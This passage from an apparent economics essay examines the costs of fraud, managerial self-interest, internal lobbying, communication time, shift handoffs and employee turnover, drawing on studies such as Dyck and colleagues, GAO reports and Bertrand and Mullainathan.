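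In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. "Fraud" here means an allegation serious enough to produce a substantial settlement, because these cases almost never reach a verdict. Dyck and colleagues divide the 3.4 percent by a detection rate of 33 percent to get their main result, that about 10 percent of large companies were committing fraud, detected or not. Using the 47 percent detection rate for shareholder lawsuits, the type of case they were counting, would lower the estimate to 7 percent. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven was committing fraud.

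Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost of fraud using two figures from other research. A company loses about 25 percent of its share value when a fraud comes to light. For undetected fraud, the researchers used the gap in shareholder returns between companies whose accounts look manipulated and other companies, which is about 10.9 percentage points a year. Weighting these figures by the detection rate gives an average loss of 15.6 percent per fraudulent company. With 10 percent of companies committing fraud, the annual loss is 1.6 percent of the value of all shares, or $830 billion in 2021.

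This total is probably too high on its own assumptions. The frauds in the lawsuit data spanned nearly two years on average, but the 25 percent fall in a company's shares happens only once. Spreading that fall over two years would reduce the annual loss to about 1.2 percent. The 10.9 points may also include poor returns unrelated to fraud. Neither percentage is a fraction of a year's output, because share values reflect profits that investors expect far into the future.

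### Fraud against the federal government

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates in *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) that the federal government lost $233 billion to $521 billion a year to fraud in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, or about 3 to 7 percent of the money it committed. Over the same period, agencies reported only $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion a year in fraud confirmed in court.

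GAO used a simulation to fill this gap. It collected data from 12 agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal spending commitments, and sorted the data into proven fraud and several stages of suspected fraud, including allegations that nobody had fully investigated. For each agency, the simulation randomly drew a number of frauds from the range in the records, and then a loss for each fraud. GAO generally assumed that there were as many undetected frauds as suspected ones, but that each undetected fraud cost less. It ran the simulation 1,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 90 percent of the results.

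That range shows how much the results vary if GAO's assumptions are roughly right, but not how wrong those assumptions might be. GAO got similar totals from 12 models of undetected fraud, but all of them extrapolated from the suspected cases. GAO also compared its result with other estimates, including ACFE's 5 percent, although it warned elsewhere in the report that surveys of opinion can be biased. The agreement between the two figures therefore only weakly supports either.

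The White House budget office objected that interest on the national debt and other large items carry little or no risk of fraud, so the fraud rate in the remaining programs would have to be implausibly high. GAO replied that its percentages do not apply to individual programs and that the top of the range reflects unusually risky periods. The budget office's arithmetic is sound, but some programs had very high fraud rates during the pandemic. In a separate study based partly on a sample of payments, GAO estimated that 11 to 15 percent of spending on unemployment benefits between April 2020 and May 2023 went to fraud.

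Improper payments are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. News reports often confuse them with fraud, but they also include payments that result from clerical errors or lack the right documents. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that agencies estimated improper payments at $186 billion in fiscal year 2025, of which 82 percent was overpayment. Every fraudulent payment is improper, but the estimate for fraud can still exceed the one for improper payments, because the latter covers only 64 programs and its reviewers check whether documents are present but not whether they are forged.

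Outsiders commit much of the fraud in GAO's estimate, such as people who claim benefits under false names or suppliers who bill for equipment that patients don't need. They would still cheat even if every official wanted the same result. Better cooperation between officials might catch more of them, but only fraud that officials commit or knowingly allow is an agency cost within the government. Tax fraud is even less like an agency cost, since taxpayers don't work for the government. The 2024 range excludes it, and GAO's *Tax Fraud*, published in September 2026, estimates it separately at $116 billion to $304 billion a year.

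### Stolen money and lost output

When a cashier takes $100 from the till, the money moves from the shop's owner to the cashier, but the shop has still served the same customers. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that what society loses from theft is the effort thieves put into stealing and others put into stopping them. An estimate of stolen money can therefore be far above or below the output lost. Even if organizations lost 5 percent of revenue and all of it were lost output, the multiplier would be only 1.05. With the retailers' figure for staff theft, it would be 1.005.

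Controls against fraud take real work. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required public companies to check their financial controls more thoroughly. Dyck and colleagues estimate that compliance costs $3.8 million per company, or $19.9 billion a year in total. They calculate that the law would pay for itself if it lowered the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 percent, which would save shareholders about $25 billion. The case is less clear for the economy as a whole, because other people gain some of what shareholders lose. But the $25 billion also leaves out losses to lenders, suppliers and employees.

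Fraud also distorts decisions. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years, partly by buying other companies on bad terms, and those purchases alone cost it $300 million. A purchasing manager who takes bribes may choose a worse supplier. Some embezzlers won't take even a week off because a colleague might see their accounts. ACFE lists refusing to take vacations, with a median loss of $250,000, among the warning signs with the highest median losses.

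Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) found a similar effect on a smaller scale in 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. The drop in identifiable theft was worth very little, but revenue rose by about 7 percent, probably because waiters who could no longer make money by stealing worked harder for tips and sold more drinks. Some of the increase may instead be sales that staff had kept off the books, which would be a transfer from staff to the restaurant.

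The 25 percent fall in a company's share value after a fraud comes to light is almost entirely a loss of reputation. Customers, suppliers and investors either leave or demand better terms. Total output falls if no bank will finance one of the company's projects, but not if a customer moves to an equally good competitor. Distrust can also limit a company's size when nobody has stolen anything. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) found that the size of Indian textile companies depended more on how many male relatives the owner could appoint as managers than on how well the company was run. Owners feared that managers from outside the family would steal from them.

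## Managers who serve themselves: ownership, control and internal politics

An Indian textile owner could keep control by appointing relatives as managers, but shareholders in a large public company rely on strangers, who can cost them a great deal of money without stealing any. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means reported that 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance had no shareholder or group with a big enough stake to control the managers. Managers' own stakes are usually small. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large public companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the shares.

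A chief executive with such a small stake bears little of the cost when he spends company money on perks such as a private jet, or lets cash pile up so that he never has to ask investors for more. He may engage in what economists call empire building, buying other companies because running a bigger one brings more pay and prestige. He may also put off unpleasant jobs, such as closing a factory.

Perks are the easiest of these to observe, but probably not the most expensive. David Yermack (2006) found that when companies disclosed that their chief executive used company aircraft for personal trips, their shares underperformed by more than 4 percentage points a year. The flights cost far less than that, so they were more likely a symptom of lax management than the main cause of the loss.

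### Firms run by their only owner

A manager who owns all of a firm's shares has no conflict of interest with its owners. Ang, Cole and Lin (2000), in *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, therefore treated such firms as having zero agency costs and compared them with others in a sample of 1,708 small American corporations. They measured agency costs by operating expenses per dollar of sales, which should rise with perks and inflated salaries, and by sales per dollar of assets, which should fall when equipment is idle or badly chosen. By these measures, agency costs were higher when an outsider ran the firm, fell as the manager's stake grew, and rose with the number of shareholders who were not managers.

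The data came from a voluntary telephone survey of small businesses, so they are weak evidence about the whole economy. Gogineni, Linn and Yadav, in *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms*, repeated the comparison with more than 42,000 private and public British firms and confirmed the main results. In private firms, they found that conflict between a controlling shareholder and the minority raised operating expenses about four times as much as conflict between owners and managers. Firms with both conflicts lost more than the sum of the two separate effects. A second large shareholder, who could challenge the first, reduced the loss.

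Gogineni and colleagues estimate that all these conflicts add operating expenses equal to 5.6 percent of British GDP and reduce earnings by 3.2 percent of GDP. They call these back-of-the-envelope estimates. If all the lost earnings were lost output, the output multiplier would be 1.03. But some are probably transfers, for example to overpaid managers, which do not reduce GDP.

The benchmark is also flawed because a sole owner can take her income as profit instead of salary, which makes her firm's expenses look low even though her work is worth as much as a hired manager's. Firms that bring in outside managers may also be growing faster or doing more complicated work. Gogineni and colleagues adjusted for firms' characteristics and for the fact that firms choose their own ownership structure, but such adjustments may not be complete.

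### Laws that protected managers from takeover

In a hostile takeover, a buyer bypasses the managers and makes an offer directly to the shareholders. The new owner often replaces the managers, so the threat of a takeover gives them a reason to look after shareholders. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states weakened that threat with business combination laws. If a buyer acquired a large stake without the board's prior approval, these laws made the buyer wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Many buyers had planned to repay their loans by selling those assets, so the laws gave managers something close to a veto over hostile takeovers.

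A state's law applied to companies registered there, wherever they operated. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy. The researchers used about 225,000 yearly observations of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

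After the laws passed, wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar staff. Companies had been closing or selling about 9 percent of their plants each year and building or buying nearly 7 percent. Both rates fell by roughly 2 percentage points, and company size hardly changed. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager would rather have a quiet life than build an empire. The only sign of empire building was in head offices and similar sites, where staff grew by about a tenth.

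The protected plants also dropped by just over one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking, and their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points. A change in rank can't be converted into a share of output. Part of the fall in return on capital must come from higher wages, which are a transfer to workers. The estimated fall shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.2 points when the researchers allowed for different yearly shocks to large and small plants.

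Competition seems to partly replace the threat of takeover as a check on managers. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that performance fell after anti-takeover laws were passed only in industries with little competition, where wages, input costs and overheads rose.

Later research has made all these results much less convincing. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that 38 states had strong earlier antitakeover laws until a 1982 Supreme Court decision. Many companies were therefore well protected for about half of the period that researchers had treated as unprotected. They examined seven company-level measures, including return on assets and overhead spending. When they accounted for other laws, court decisions and companies' own defenses, the effect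 of business combination laws became insignificant for four measures. For five, the effect came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the laws, perhaps because they already expected trouble. Executives of the bus company Greyhound, for example, had written nearly all of Arizona's law.

Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, retested research on state antitakeover laws with newer statistical methods and found little evidence of any consistent effect. One likely reason is that boards could already use a "poison pill", which dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by issuing rights to the other shareholders, so the laws may have added little protection. If so, the threat of takeover may barely have changed, and the weak results do not show that managers behave well without it.

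### What debt and cash reveal about managers

Researchers can also infer the loss from a company's financial decisions. Interest payments reduce taxable profit, so borrowing saves tax. Yet many companies borrow much less than the saving would seem to justify, even allowing for the risk of bankruptcy. Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2012), in *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics*, suggest that self-interested managers avoid debt because they cannot spend money on themselves once it has been paid to lenders as interest.

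A simplified example shows how little self-dealing it takes to discourage borrowing. Suppose the tax rate is 20 percent and a manager owns 5 percent of the shares. He also takes 2 percent of the cash left after interest and tax. The company can borrow without risk of default, and it pays the borrowed money out to shareholders. Another dollar of yearly interest would reduce the remaining cash by 80 cents, so the manager would take 1.6 cents less. Shareholders together would gain 21.6 cents, with 20 cents in tax savings and the 1.6 cents he no longer takes. His 5 percent of that gain is 1.08 cents, less than the 1.6 cents he loses, so he prefers not to borrow. If he took 1 percent of the cash, he would lose 0.8 cents and gain 1.04, so he would choose to borrow.

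Morellec and colleagues' full model adds the costs of bankruptcy and of changing the amount of debt. For each possible degree of self-dealing, it predicts how much a company will borrow, how much its debt will vary and how slowly it will adjust that debt. The researchers find the degree whose predictions best match each company's actual borrowing, then use the model to calculate the cost to shareholders. The average cost was 1.5 percent of the value of the shares and the median was 0.45 percent, so a few companies accounted for much of the loss.

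*Agency Conflicts Around the World* (2017), a later paper by the same researchers, fits a related model to 12,652 companies in 14 countries. The model covers conflicts between controlling and minority shareholders, and between shareholders and lenders. In a summary of the results, Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff put the average loss from these conflicts at 5.4 percent of company value. Of that loss, 57 percent was a transfer from one group to another, and the other 43 percent, or about 2.3 percent of company value, was a net loss from distorted financial decisions.

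Cash holdings can also reveal conflicts between managers and shareholders. A company benefits from keeping some cash because raising money from outside is expensive, but a manager who can spend it on himself will want to keep more. Nikolov and Whited (2014), in *Agency Conflicts and Cash*, estimated a model in which managers own few shares, earn more for running a bigger company and enjoy perks. Perks had the strongest effect on cash holdings. Estimates from an earlier version that Nikolov presented, which also included bonuses tied to current profit, implied that conflicts of interest increased cash by 22 percent and cost shareholders about 6 percent.

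Shareholders seem to lose much less of each additional dollar a company keeps. Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, used a similar model and estimated that managers' self-interest reduced the value of an extra dollar by 1.3 cents. They contrast this with a 1994 study by Olivier Blanchard and colleagues of 11 companies that received cash windfalls, where the median gain to shareholders was only 30 percent of the windfall. But those companies had poor investment opportunities, so their managers had unusually few good uses for the money.

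Self-dealing can also destroy more value than the manager gains. *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* estimates that in the half of companies with the most self-dealing, managers take 0.8 percent of net income. Their self-dealing lowers the combined value of all companies by 1.7 percent, presumably because these managers also make worse investment decisions.

Incentives meant to align managers with shareholders create another cost. Paying chief executives in shares motivates them to raise the share price, but it also exposes them to risk they may dislike. *CEO attributes, compensation, and firm value* (Page, 2018) used a model of pay and effort to estimate that removing chief executives' influence over their boards would raise shareholder value in a typical company by 1.74 percent. Making them indifferent to risk would raise it by 16.12 percent, probably because boards could then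 tie pay much more closely to results. An earlier paper, *CEO ownership and firm value*, estimated that chief executives already give 94.7 percent of the greatest possible effort, which suggests that the remaining few percent can be very valuable.

These estimates depend heavily on whether the models include all the important reasons for a decision. A cautious manager may avoid debt because he fears a credit crisis, and researchers whose model omits that fear will mistake his caution for self-interest. The debt and cash models also do not measure the loss when nobody makes the effort to develop a new product. As with the cost of fraud to shareholders, a 5 percent loss in share value cannot be treated as a 5 percent loss in a year's output.

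### What changes after a buyout

In a leveraged buyout, investors borrow heavily to buy all of a company's shares and often give its managers a much larger stake. Debt payments leave managers little spare cash to waste. Steven Kaplan (1989) studied 76 large American buyouts from 1980 to 1986 in which managers took part. In the three years after each buyout, operating income generally rose and investment spending fell.

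Frank Lichtenberg and Donald Siegel (1990) found that factories were 2 percent more productive than their industry average before a buyout and 8.3 percent more productive afterward, an output multiplier of about 1.06. Steven Davis and colleagues (2019) studied thousands of buyouts from 1980 to 2013 and found that labor productivity at the acquired companies rose by about 8 percent relative to similar companies. Over two years, employment fell by 13 percent at companies that had been public and rose by 13 percent at those that had been private.

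These gains are probably not all due to better incentives. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that a change of ownership can also bring in new managers, and that investors are unlikely to buy a company whose business they expect to get worse, so some of these companies would have improved anyway.

Corporate jets provide clearer evidence of self-interest, because good business prospects are unlikely to make a company give up its planes. Jesse Edgerton (2012) found that companies owned by private equity funds had jet fleets 40 percent smaller on average than those of similar public companies, and that fleets shrank by a similar amount after buyouts. However, jets are a tiny part of most companies' costs.

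### Lobbying inside the organization

Chief executives face the same problem with the people below them, who want promotions, budgets and easier assignments. In 1988 the economist Paul Milgrom argued that employees who can sway decisions about these things shift effort from productive work to influence activity, such as flattering the boss or preparing a one-sided case for a bigger budget.

Gordon Tullock's contest model shows how much effort lobbying for a promotion could use up. Suppose *n* employees each value the promotion at *V*, and each one's chance of getting it equals their share of all the lobbying. If an employee spends *x* and the others spend *Y* in total, the employee's expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. The employee stops when one more dollar of lobbying raises the expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all the employees behave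 alike, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

In the model, two rivals for a promotion worth $10,000 would each put $2,500 worth of effort into lobbying, and ten rivals would each put in $900, or $9,000 in total. Each rival's chance of winning would be the same if nobody lobbied. The model overstates the waste to the extent that people compete by doing useful work or giving the boss accurate information.

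Milgrom argued that an organization can discourage lobbying by limiting its managers' discretion. If promotion depends only on seniority, nobody has a reason to flatter the boss, but the organization will sometimes promote the wrong person. These mistakes are part of the agency cost of influence activity, although a record of how employees spend their time would not show them.

Alain de Janvry and colleagues (2023) tested for influence activity in a field experiment with more than 3,000 junior employees of local governments in China. Each employee had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose which one would write the performance evaluation. They told some employees in advance which supervisor it would be and did not tell the others.

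Employees who knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them tried to win that supervisor's favor, and their coworkers noticed some of it. Employees who did not know performed significantly better. This is strong evidence that influence activity reduces useful effort, because who knew was decided at random. It does not measure the full loss, since employees who did not know could still try to please both supervisors. The results also rely on assessments of performance rather than counts of output, so they do not yield an output multiplier.

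Influence activity may explain many other odd habits in organizations. In *Firm Inefficiency*, Robin Hanson lists more than 20 apparent inefficiencies. For example, firms wait for a downturn or a takeover before dismissing employees whom everyone knows to be unproductive, and they rarely record whether predictions made in meetings come true. His working hypothesis is that such habits benefit the people most directly involved in them and those people's allies, and that these coalitions face stronger pressure to survive than the firm does.

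Hanson admits that each item might have an innocent explanation. For example, a firm might keep a slow employee as a reward for past work, because younger staff will be more loyal if they expect the same treatment. He also does not estimate what any of the items costs. The list is therefore best read as hypotheses to test.

Garicano and Rayo use rivalry between internal coalitions to explain why established airlines failed to develop low-cost subsidiaries and why the New York Stock Exchange was unable to introduce electronic trading. But they chose these cases because the organizations failed, and they warn that such cases are not direct evidence of cause and effect.

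### How headquarters divides the money

The managers of a company's divisions compete for its investment budget. Markus Glaser, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Zacharias Sautner (2013) obtained internal planning data from a large multinational conglomerate, a company with divisions in unrelated industries. After the company received unexpected cash, more powerful and better connected managers got more of it than their colleagues. Their units invested too much and later performed worse.

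Connections can also help a company invest well. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura (2013) found that in large American companies, division managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital. In companies with weak oversight, these ties made investment less efficient, as one would expect from favoritism. But where headquarters had trouble getting information about its divisions, they made investment more efficient, probably because the chief executive got better information from people he knew. Such ties can therefore raise agency costs while lowering coordination costs.

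Studies disagree about whether conglomerates as a group invest badly. Oguzhan Ozbas and David Scharfstein (2010) found that conglomerates' divisions in promising industries invested less than independent companies in the same industries. The gap was larger where top managers owned few shares, which suggests a conflict of interest. Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips (2002) used data on individual factories and found that most conglomerates expanded their divisions in a way consistent with maximizing profit.

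### The dispute over the diversification discount

If internal politics wastes a lot of money, a conglomerate should be worth less than its divisions would be as separate companies. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek (1995) tested this by valuing each division like a typical single-industry company in the same business. Suppose a conglomerate sells $200 million of food and $100 million of chemicals a year, and typical single-industry companies are worth $1 per dollar of sales in food and $2 in chemicals. The divisions should then be worth $400 million. If the conglomerate is actually worth $344 million, its discount is 14 percent.

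Berger and Ofek found that American conglomerates were valued at an average discount of 13 to 15 percent between 1986 and 1991. If internal conflict caused all of the discount, removing the conflict would raise a conglomerate's value by 15 to 18 percent.

But conglomerates differed from other companies even before they diversified. A company in a declining industry, for example, may expand into a new one because its old business is already losing value. John Graham, Michael Lemmon and Jack Wolf (2002) found that many of the businesses conglomerates bought were already valued at a discount before the purchase, which explained much of the apparent loss. When Belén Villalonga (2004) compared diversified companies with single-industry companies that had been similarly likely to diversify, the discount disappeared.

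Villalonga also questioned the data. Companies have some freedom in how they divide their business into segments in financial reports, and one reported segment may cover several industries. In another 2004 study, she used a census of business establishments to identify what companies actually did. In that data, diversified companies had a premium instead of a discount.

Even if the discount is real, conflicts between managers and shareholders may explain only a small part of it. Daniel Hoechle and colleagues (2012) found that the discount shrank by 16 to 21 percent when they accounted for differences in corporate governance, such as the makeup of the board and the managers' shareholdings. If the same share applies to Berger and Ofek's estimate, governance explains a loss of 2 to 3 percent of company value. Governance explained more of the discount in some of their other statistical models,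 and in one type of model the discount disappeared.

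## Time spent communicating and knowledge lost when people leave

People spend working hours lobbying the boss and telling colleagues what they need to know. The second is necessary even when everyone agrees. The time spent communicating is separate from the loss when a message fails to get through, and from the value of what people achieve when it does. A five-minute phone call that prevents an hour of duplicated work saves 55 minutes overall, but a survey of office habits would record only the five minutes.

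### How many hours people spend communicating

Atlassian reports a 2023 survey by its video-messaging business, Loom, in which 1,500 US office workers reported spending an average of 3 hours and 43 minutes a day on email, messages, and phone or video calls, or about 19 hours in a five-day week. Grammarly, which sells writing software, found that knowledge workers spent almost 20 hours a week on written communication alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since the larger one leaves out calls. People answer such surveys from memory, and one person may count an hour of drafting a report as communication while another counts it as work.

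Software logs don't depend on memory, but they cover only what the software can record. Microsoft reported in 2023 that people using its office programs spent 57 percent of their time in those programs on meetings, email and chat, and 43 percent on documents, spreadsheets and presentations. These percentages leave out work done away from the programs, such as an engineer testing a part or a nurse changing a dressing, so they are not shares of the whole working day. In 2025 Microsoft reported that the average user received 117 emails and 153 chat messages each working day. People skim most of those emails in less than a minute, so message counts are a poor guide to hours spent communicating.

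Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same logs depending on what they count. Evan DeFilippis and colleagues (2020) used email and calendar records from 3.1 million people in 16 cities to study the first pandemic lockdowns. The number of meetings per person rose by 13 percent, but the average meeting became 20 percent shorter, so total time in meetings fell by about 12 percent.

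Diaries and direct observation cover the whole day, usually for far fewer people. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2020) collected a week of diaries from each of 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing companies in six countries. The executives spent about 70 percent of their working time interacting with others. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) had assistants follow junior doctors at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada for 8,128 hours. The doctors spent about 12 percent of their time with patients and families and 16 percent at a computer.

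Administration overlaps with communication because much of it is writing for someone else. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American doctors, mostly during office hours, and found that they spent 49 percent of their time on electronic records and desk work and 27 percent directly with patients. In a 2018 survey of more than 11,000 American researchers with federal grants, respondents estimated that proposals, reports and other requirements took up 44 percent of their research time. These hours include both agency and coordination costs. Funders require some of the paperwork because they don't fully trust researchers, while a doctor may write notes both to protect the hospital from a lawsuit and to warn the next doctor about an allergy.

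### Why a large share of time is not a large waste

The American sales agents in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, a field experiment by Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, spend more than 80 percent of their day talking to customers or waiting for a call, and all of their output comes from talking. Even communication purely between employees is at the right level only when one more minute of it would save exactly one minute elsewhere. That level could be half the day for a team designing an aircraft and a few minutes for a team planting trees.

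The share of time spent communicating can also rise when nobody communicates more. Suppose an analyst spends four hours a day in meetings and four writing reports. If better software halves the writing time and she goes home early, meetings rise from 50 to 67 percent of her workday, although she has become more productive.

Showing that time spent communicating is wasted requires a measure of output. Michael Gibbs, Friederike Mengel and Christoph Siemroth (2023) used such a measure to study more than 10,000 professionals at an Indian technology company who began working from home during the pandemic. These employees spent more hours in meetings and other coordination, had less uninterrupted time, and produced 8 to 19 percent less per hour. The extra coordination probably caused some of this decline, but school closures and other disruptions from the pandemic may also have contributed.

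Software companies often estimate the full cost of conversations without subtracting the value of what they achieve. Atlassian, for example, says the time in Loom's survey adds up to 252 million hours a day and costs companies over $21 billion a week, or about $17 an hour.

Grammarly's *The State of Business Communication* gives a more widely quoted estimate, that poor communication costs US businesses $1.2 trillion a year. This is based on a Harris Poll survey in which business leaders estimated that their teams lost 7.47 hours a week to poor communication. The 2022 press release on Business Wire converts this to $12,506 per employee a year. The lost time adds up to 388 hours over 52 weeks, which implies a rate of about $32 an hour. Dividing $1.2 trillion by $12,506 gives 96 million employees. Grammarly's claim that a company with 500 employees loses $6.25 million is the per-employee figure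 multiplied by 500.

The calculation therefore depends on managers' guesses about other people's time. They had no common standard for which hours were lost, and some may have included any meeting they found dull. The calculation also assumes that each hour saved would produce output worth an hour's pay. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that recovering the 7.47 hours lost from a 40-hour week would multiply output by 1.23. Piece rates at the windshield company Safelite had about the same multiplier, but that figure was based on a count of windshields rather than managers' guesses.

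### Police staff in the same room

Researchers can measure the effect of a communication failure more directly when chance determines who can talk to whom. In *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations* (2020), Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier studied nearly a million incidents reported by phone to the police in Manchester, England. A call handler wrote a description of each incident, and a radio operator read it and sent an officer. Handlers and operators worked in four buildings. A computer gave each call to the next free handler, who was in the same room as the operator about a quarter of the time. The two could always message each other electronically, but they could talk face to face only when they were in the same room.

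When the handler and operator shared a room, officers reached the scene about 2 percent sooner, but the handler took 2.5 percent longer to become available for another call. For a typical incident, that is roughly 24 seconds off a 20-minute response and less than two extra seconds of the handler's time. In 2012 the force moved all its handlers to one building and its operators to two others. Response times for violent crimes then rose by 8 percent, or about a minute, though other changes in the reorganization could have contributed.

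Battiston and colleagues explain the handler's choice with a model of two queues. If a worker can deal with *a* more cases an hour than arrive, each case takes an average of 1/*a* hours to get through. Suppose the handler has spare capacity of four cases an hour and the operator two. Their average delays are 15 and 30 minutes, or 45 in total. By explaining cases in person, the handler gives up *x* of her own capacity and, in this simplified version, adds the same amount to his. The total delay in hours is then

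1/(4 − *x*) + 1/(2 + *x*)

which is smallest at *x* = 1, where each of them takes 20 minutes and the total is 40. If the handler could give the same help without using any of her own time, the total would be 35 minutes, so the time cost of communicating is five minutes.

Now suppose the handler gives the operator's delay only 36 percent as much weight as her own, because her boss judges her on how quickly she takes calls. She then chooses *x* = 0.25, and the total is 42.7 minutes. The extra 2.7 minutes are an agency cost, although they look like a communication failure.

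The Manchester handlers did respond to such incentives. They gave operators more help just after a pay upgrade, when they had little more to gain from good personal figures, and less help in the month of their performance review. They also gave more help to operators who were of the same gender or a similar age, or who had often worked with them before.

### Knowledge that colleagues do not ask for

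Experienced employees often know things that would help others but may not share them for years. At the American sales company, agents at the 75th percentile brought in about 70 percent more revenue per call than those at the 25th, even though a computer distributed the calls at random. Sandvik and colleagues divided more than 650 agents into four groups by sales team and gave every agent a randomly chosen partner. For four weeks, partners in one group held short meetings to discuss their difficult calls and wrote down each other's advice. Agents in the second group could win prizes based on their pair's joint sales. The third group had both the meetings and the prizes, and the fourth had neither.

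During those four weeks, revenue per call rose by 24 percent with meetings alone and 13 percent with prizes alone, relative to agents who had neither. The gain from prizes disappeared when the prizes ended. Agents who had held meetings were still selling 15 to 20 percent more than the comparison groups 20 weeks later, which suggests they had learned something. Agents with a high-performing partner gained the most. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020) reports an average gain from meetings of over 15 percent.

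Without the meetings, these agents had been losing at least 13 percent of the sales they could have made (1 − 1/1.15), which is a large loss for a job in which everyone works alone. Some of the extra revenue may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor, so the gain to the whole economy was probably smaller.

The agents already knew who the best sellers were and thought those colleagues would help if asked, but one agent described an "intimidation factor" that stopped her from asking. If agents kept quiet to avoid looking incompetent, they were protecting a private interest, and part of the loss was an agency cost. The prizes gave the better seller a reason to teach but did not produce lasting gains, so moral hazard among the people with the knowledge seems to have mattered less than the awkwardness of asking.

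### Handing over patients

At the end of a shift, a hospital doctor has to tell the next one about each patient, and may forget to mention a test result or a likely complication. The hospitals where Starmer and colleagues timed junior doctors introduced a standard routine called I-PASS for these conversations. The departing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, and explains what remains to be done and what to do if something goes wrong. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points back.

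*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* compares six months before handoff training with six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and errors that harmed patients fell 30 percent. Handoff conversations took 2.5 minutes per patient after the training and 2.4 before, a difference that could easily be chance, so measuring only the time spent would not have shown the improvement.

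The evidence that I-PASS caused the improvement is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The study did not randomize the introduction of I-PASS, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the training had happened. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. After allowing for the number of admissions, about two-thirds of the net drop came from two hospitals that had started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, and such high rates might have fallen even without I-PASS.

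Later randomized trials in intensive care have been disappointing. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes one in which staff felt better prepared for their shifts after handoff training, but patients did not leave sooner or spend less time on ventilators. In six Argentine pediatric intensive care units, doctors followed the I-PASS routine more closely after training, but the rate of preventable harm did not change. Intensive care staff watch patients so closely that they may catch most omissions before they cause harm. A poor message does an organization less harm when someone later checks the facts, although checking takes time.

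### What it costs to replace someone

When an employee leaves for good, the handoff is often brief or doesn't happen. The employer bears separation costs, such as final paperwork. It also bears vacancy costs, which are the output lost while the job is empty minus the wages saved. Hiring costs cover advertising and interviews. Learning costs include the newcomer's lower output and the time colleagues spend teaching them.

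As an example, take a company with 100 employees, each of whom earns $1,000 a week and produces $1,300 worth of output.

| Cost of one departure | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Two days of staff time | $400 |
| Vacancy | Six weeks at $300 of output beyond the wage | $1,800 |
| Hiring | Advertising and interviews | $3,000 |
| Learning | Half of normal output for 12 weeks | $7,800 |
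| **Total** | 13 weeks' pay | **$13,000** |

If 20 people leave each year, turnover costs the company $260,000, or 5 percent of its $5.2 million payroll. Turnover cost as a share of payroll equals the annual departure rate (here 20 percent) multiplied by the cost of one departure as a share of yearly pay (here 25 percent). If all of the cost counted as lost output, it would be 3.8 percent of what the company could produce, giving an output multiplier of 1.04.

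Thirteen weeks' pay is within the range that employers report for skilled jobs. Samuel Muehlemann and Harald Pfeifer (2016) found that recruiting a skilled worker in Germany and getting them up to speed cost more than eight weeks' pay on average. A similar Swiss study by Marc Blatter and colleagues (2012) put the cost at 10 to 17 weeks' pay. Other surveys put it at about one month's pay, which would lower the example's 5 percent to 1.7 percent.

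Departure rates also vary widely. DailyPay's *Employee Turnover in Retail* (2026) gives US separation rates for March 2026 of 4.1 percent in retail and 3.0 percent across all sectors. At those rates, separations over 12 months would equal 49 and 36 percent of jobs. The jobs people leave most often tend to be the quickest to learn, so multiplying these rates by 13 weeks' pay would be a mistake.

Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, used daily sales to measure the cost of turnover in small retail teams. Employees had to give notice before leaving, so the researchers could separate the effect of the announcement from that of the departure. A 10 percent increase in turnover cost the shops about as much as a 0.6 percent wage increase. If the cost is proportional to the number of departures, all turnover cost about 6 percent of wages. Part of this came from lower morale after a colleague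 announced a departure, and from the time the remaining staff spent on recruiting. Kuhn and Yu attribute the modest total to good personnel policies, under which only a quarter of departures left a team short of staff.

### Departures without notice

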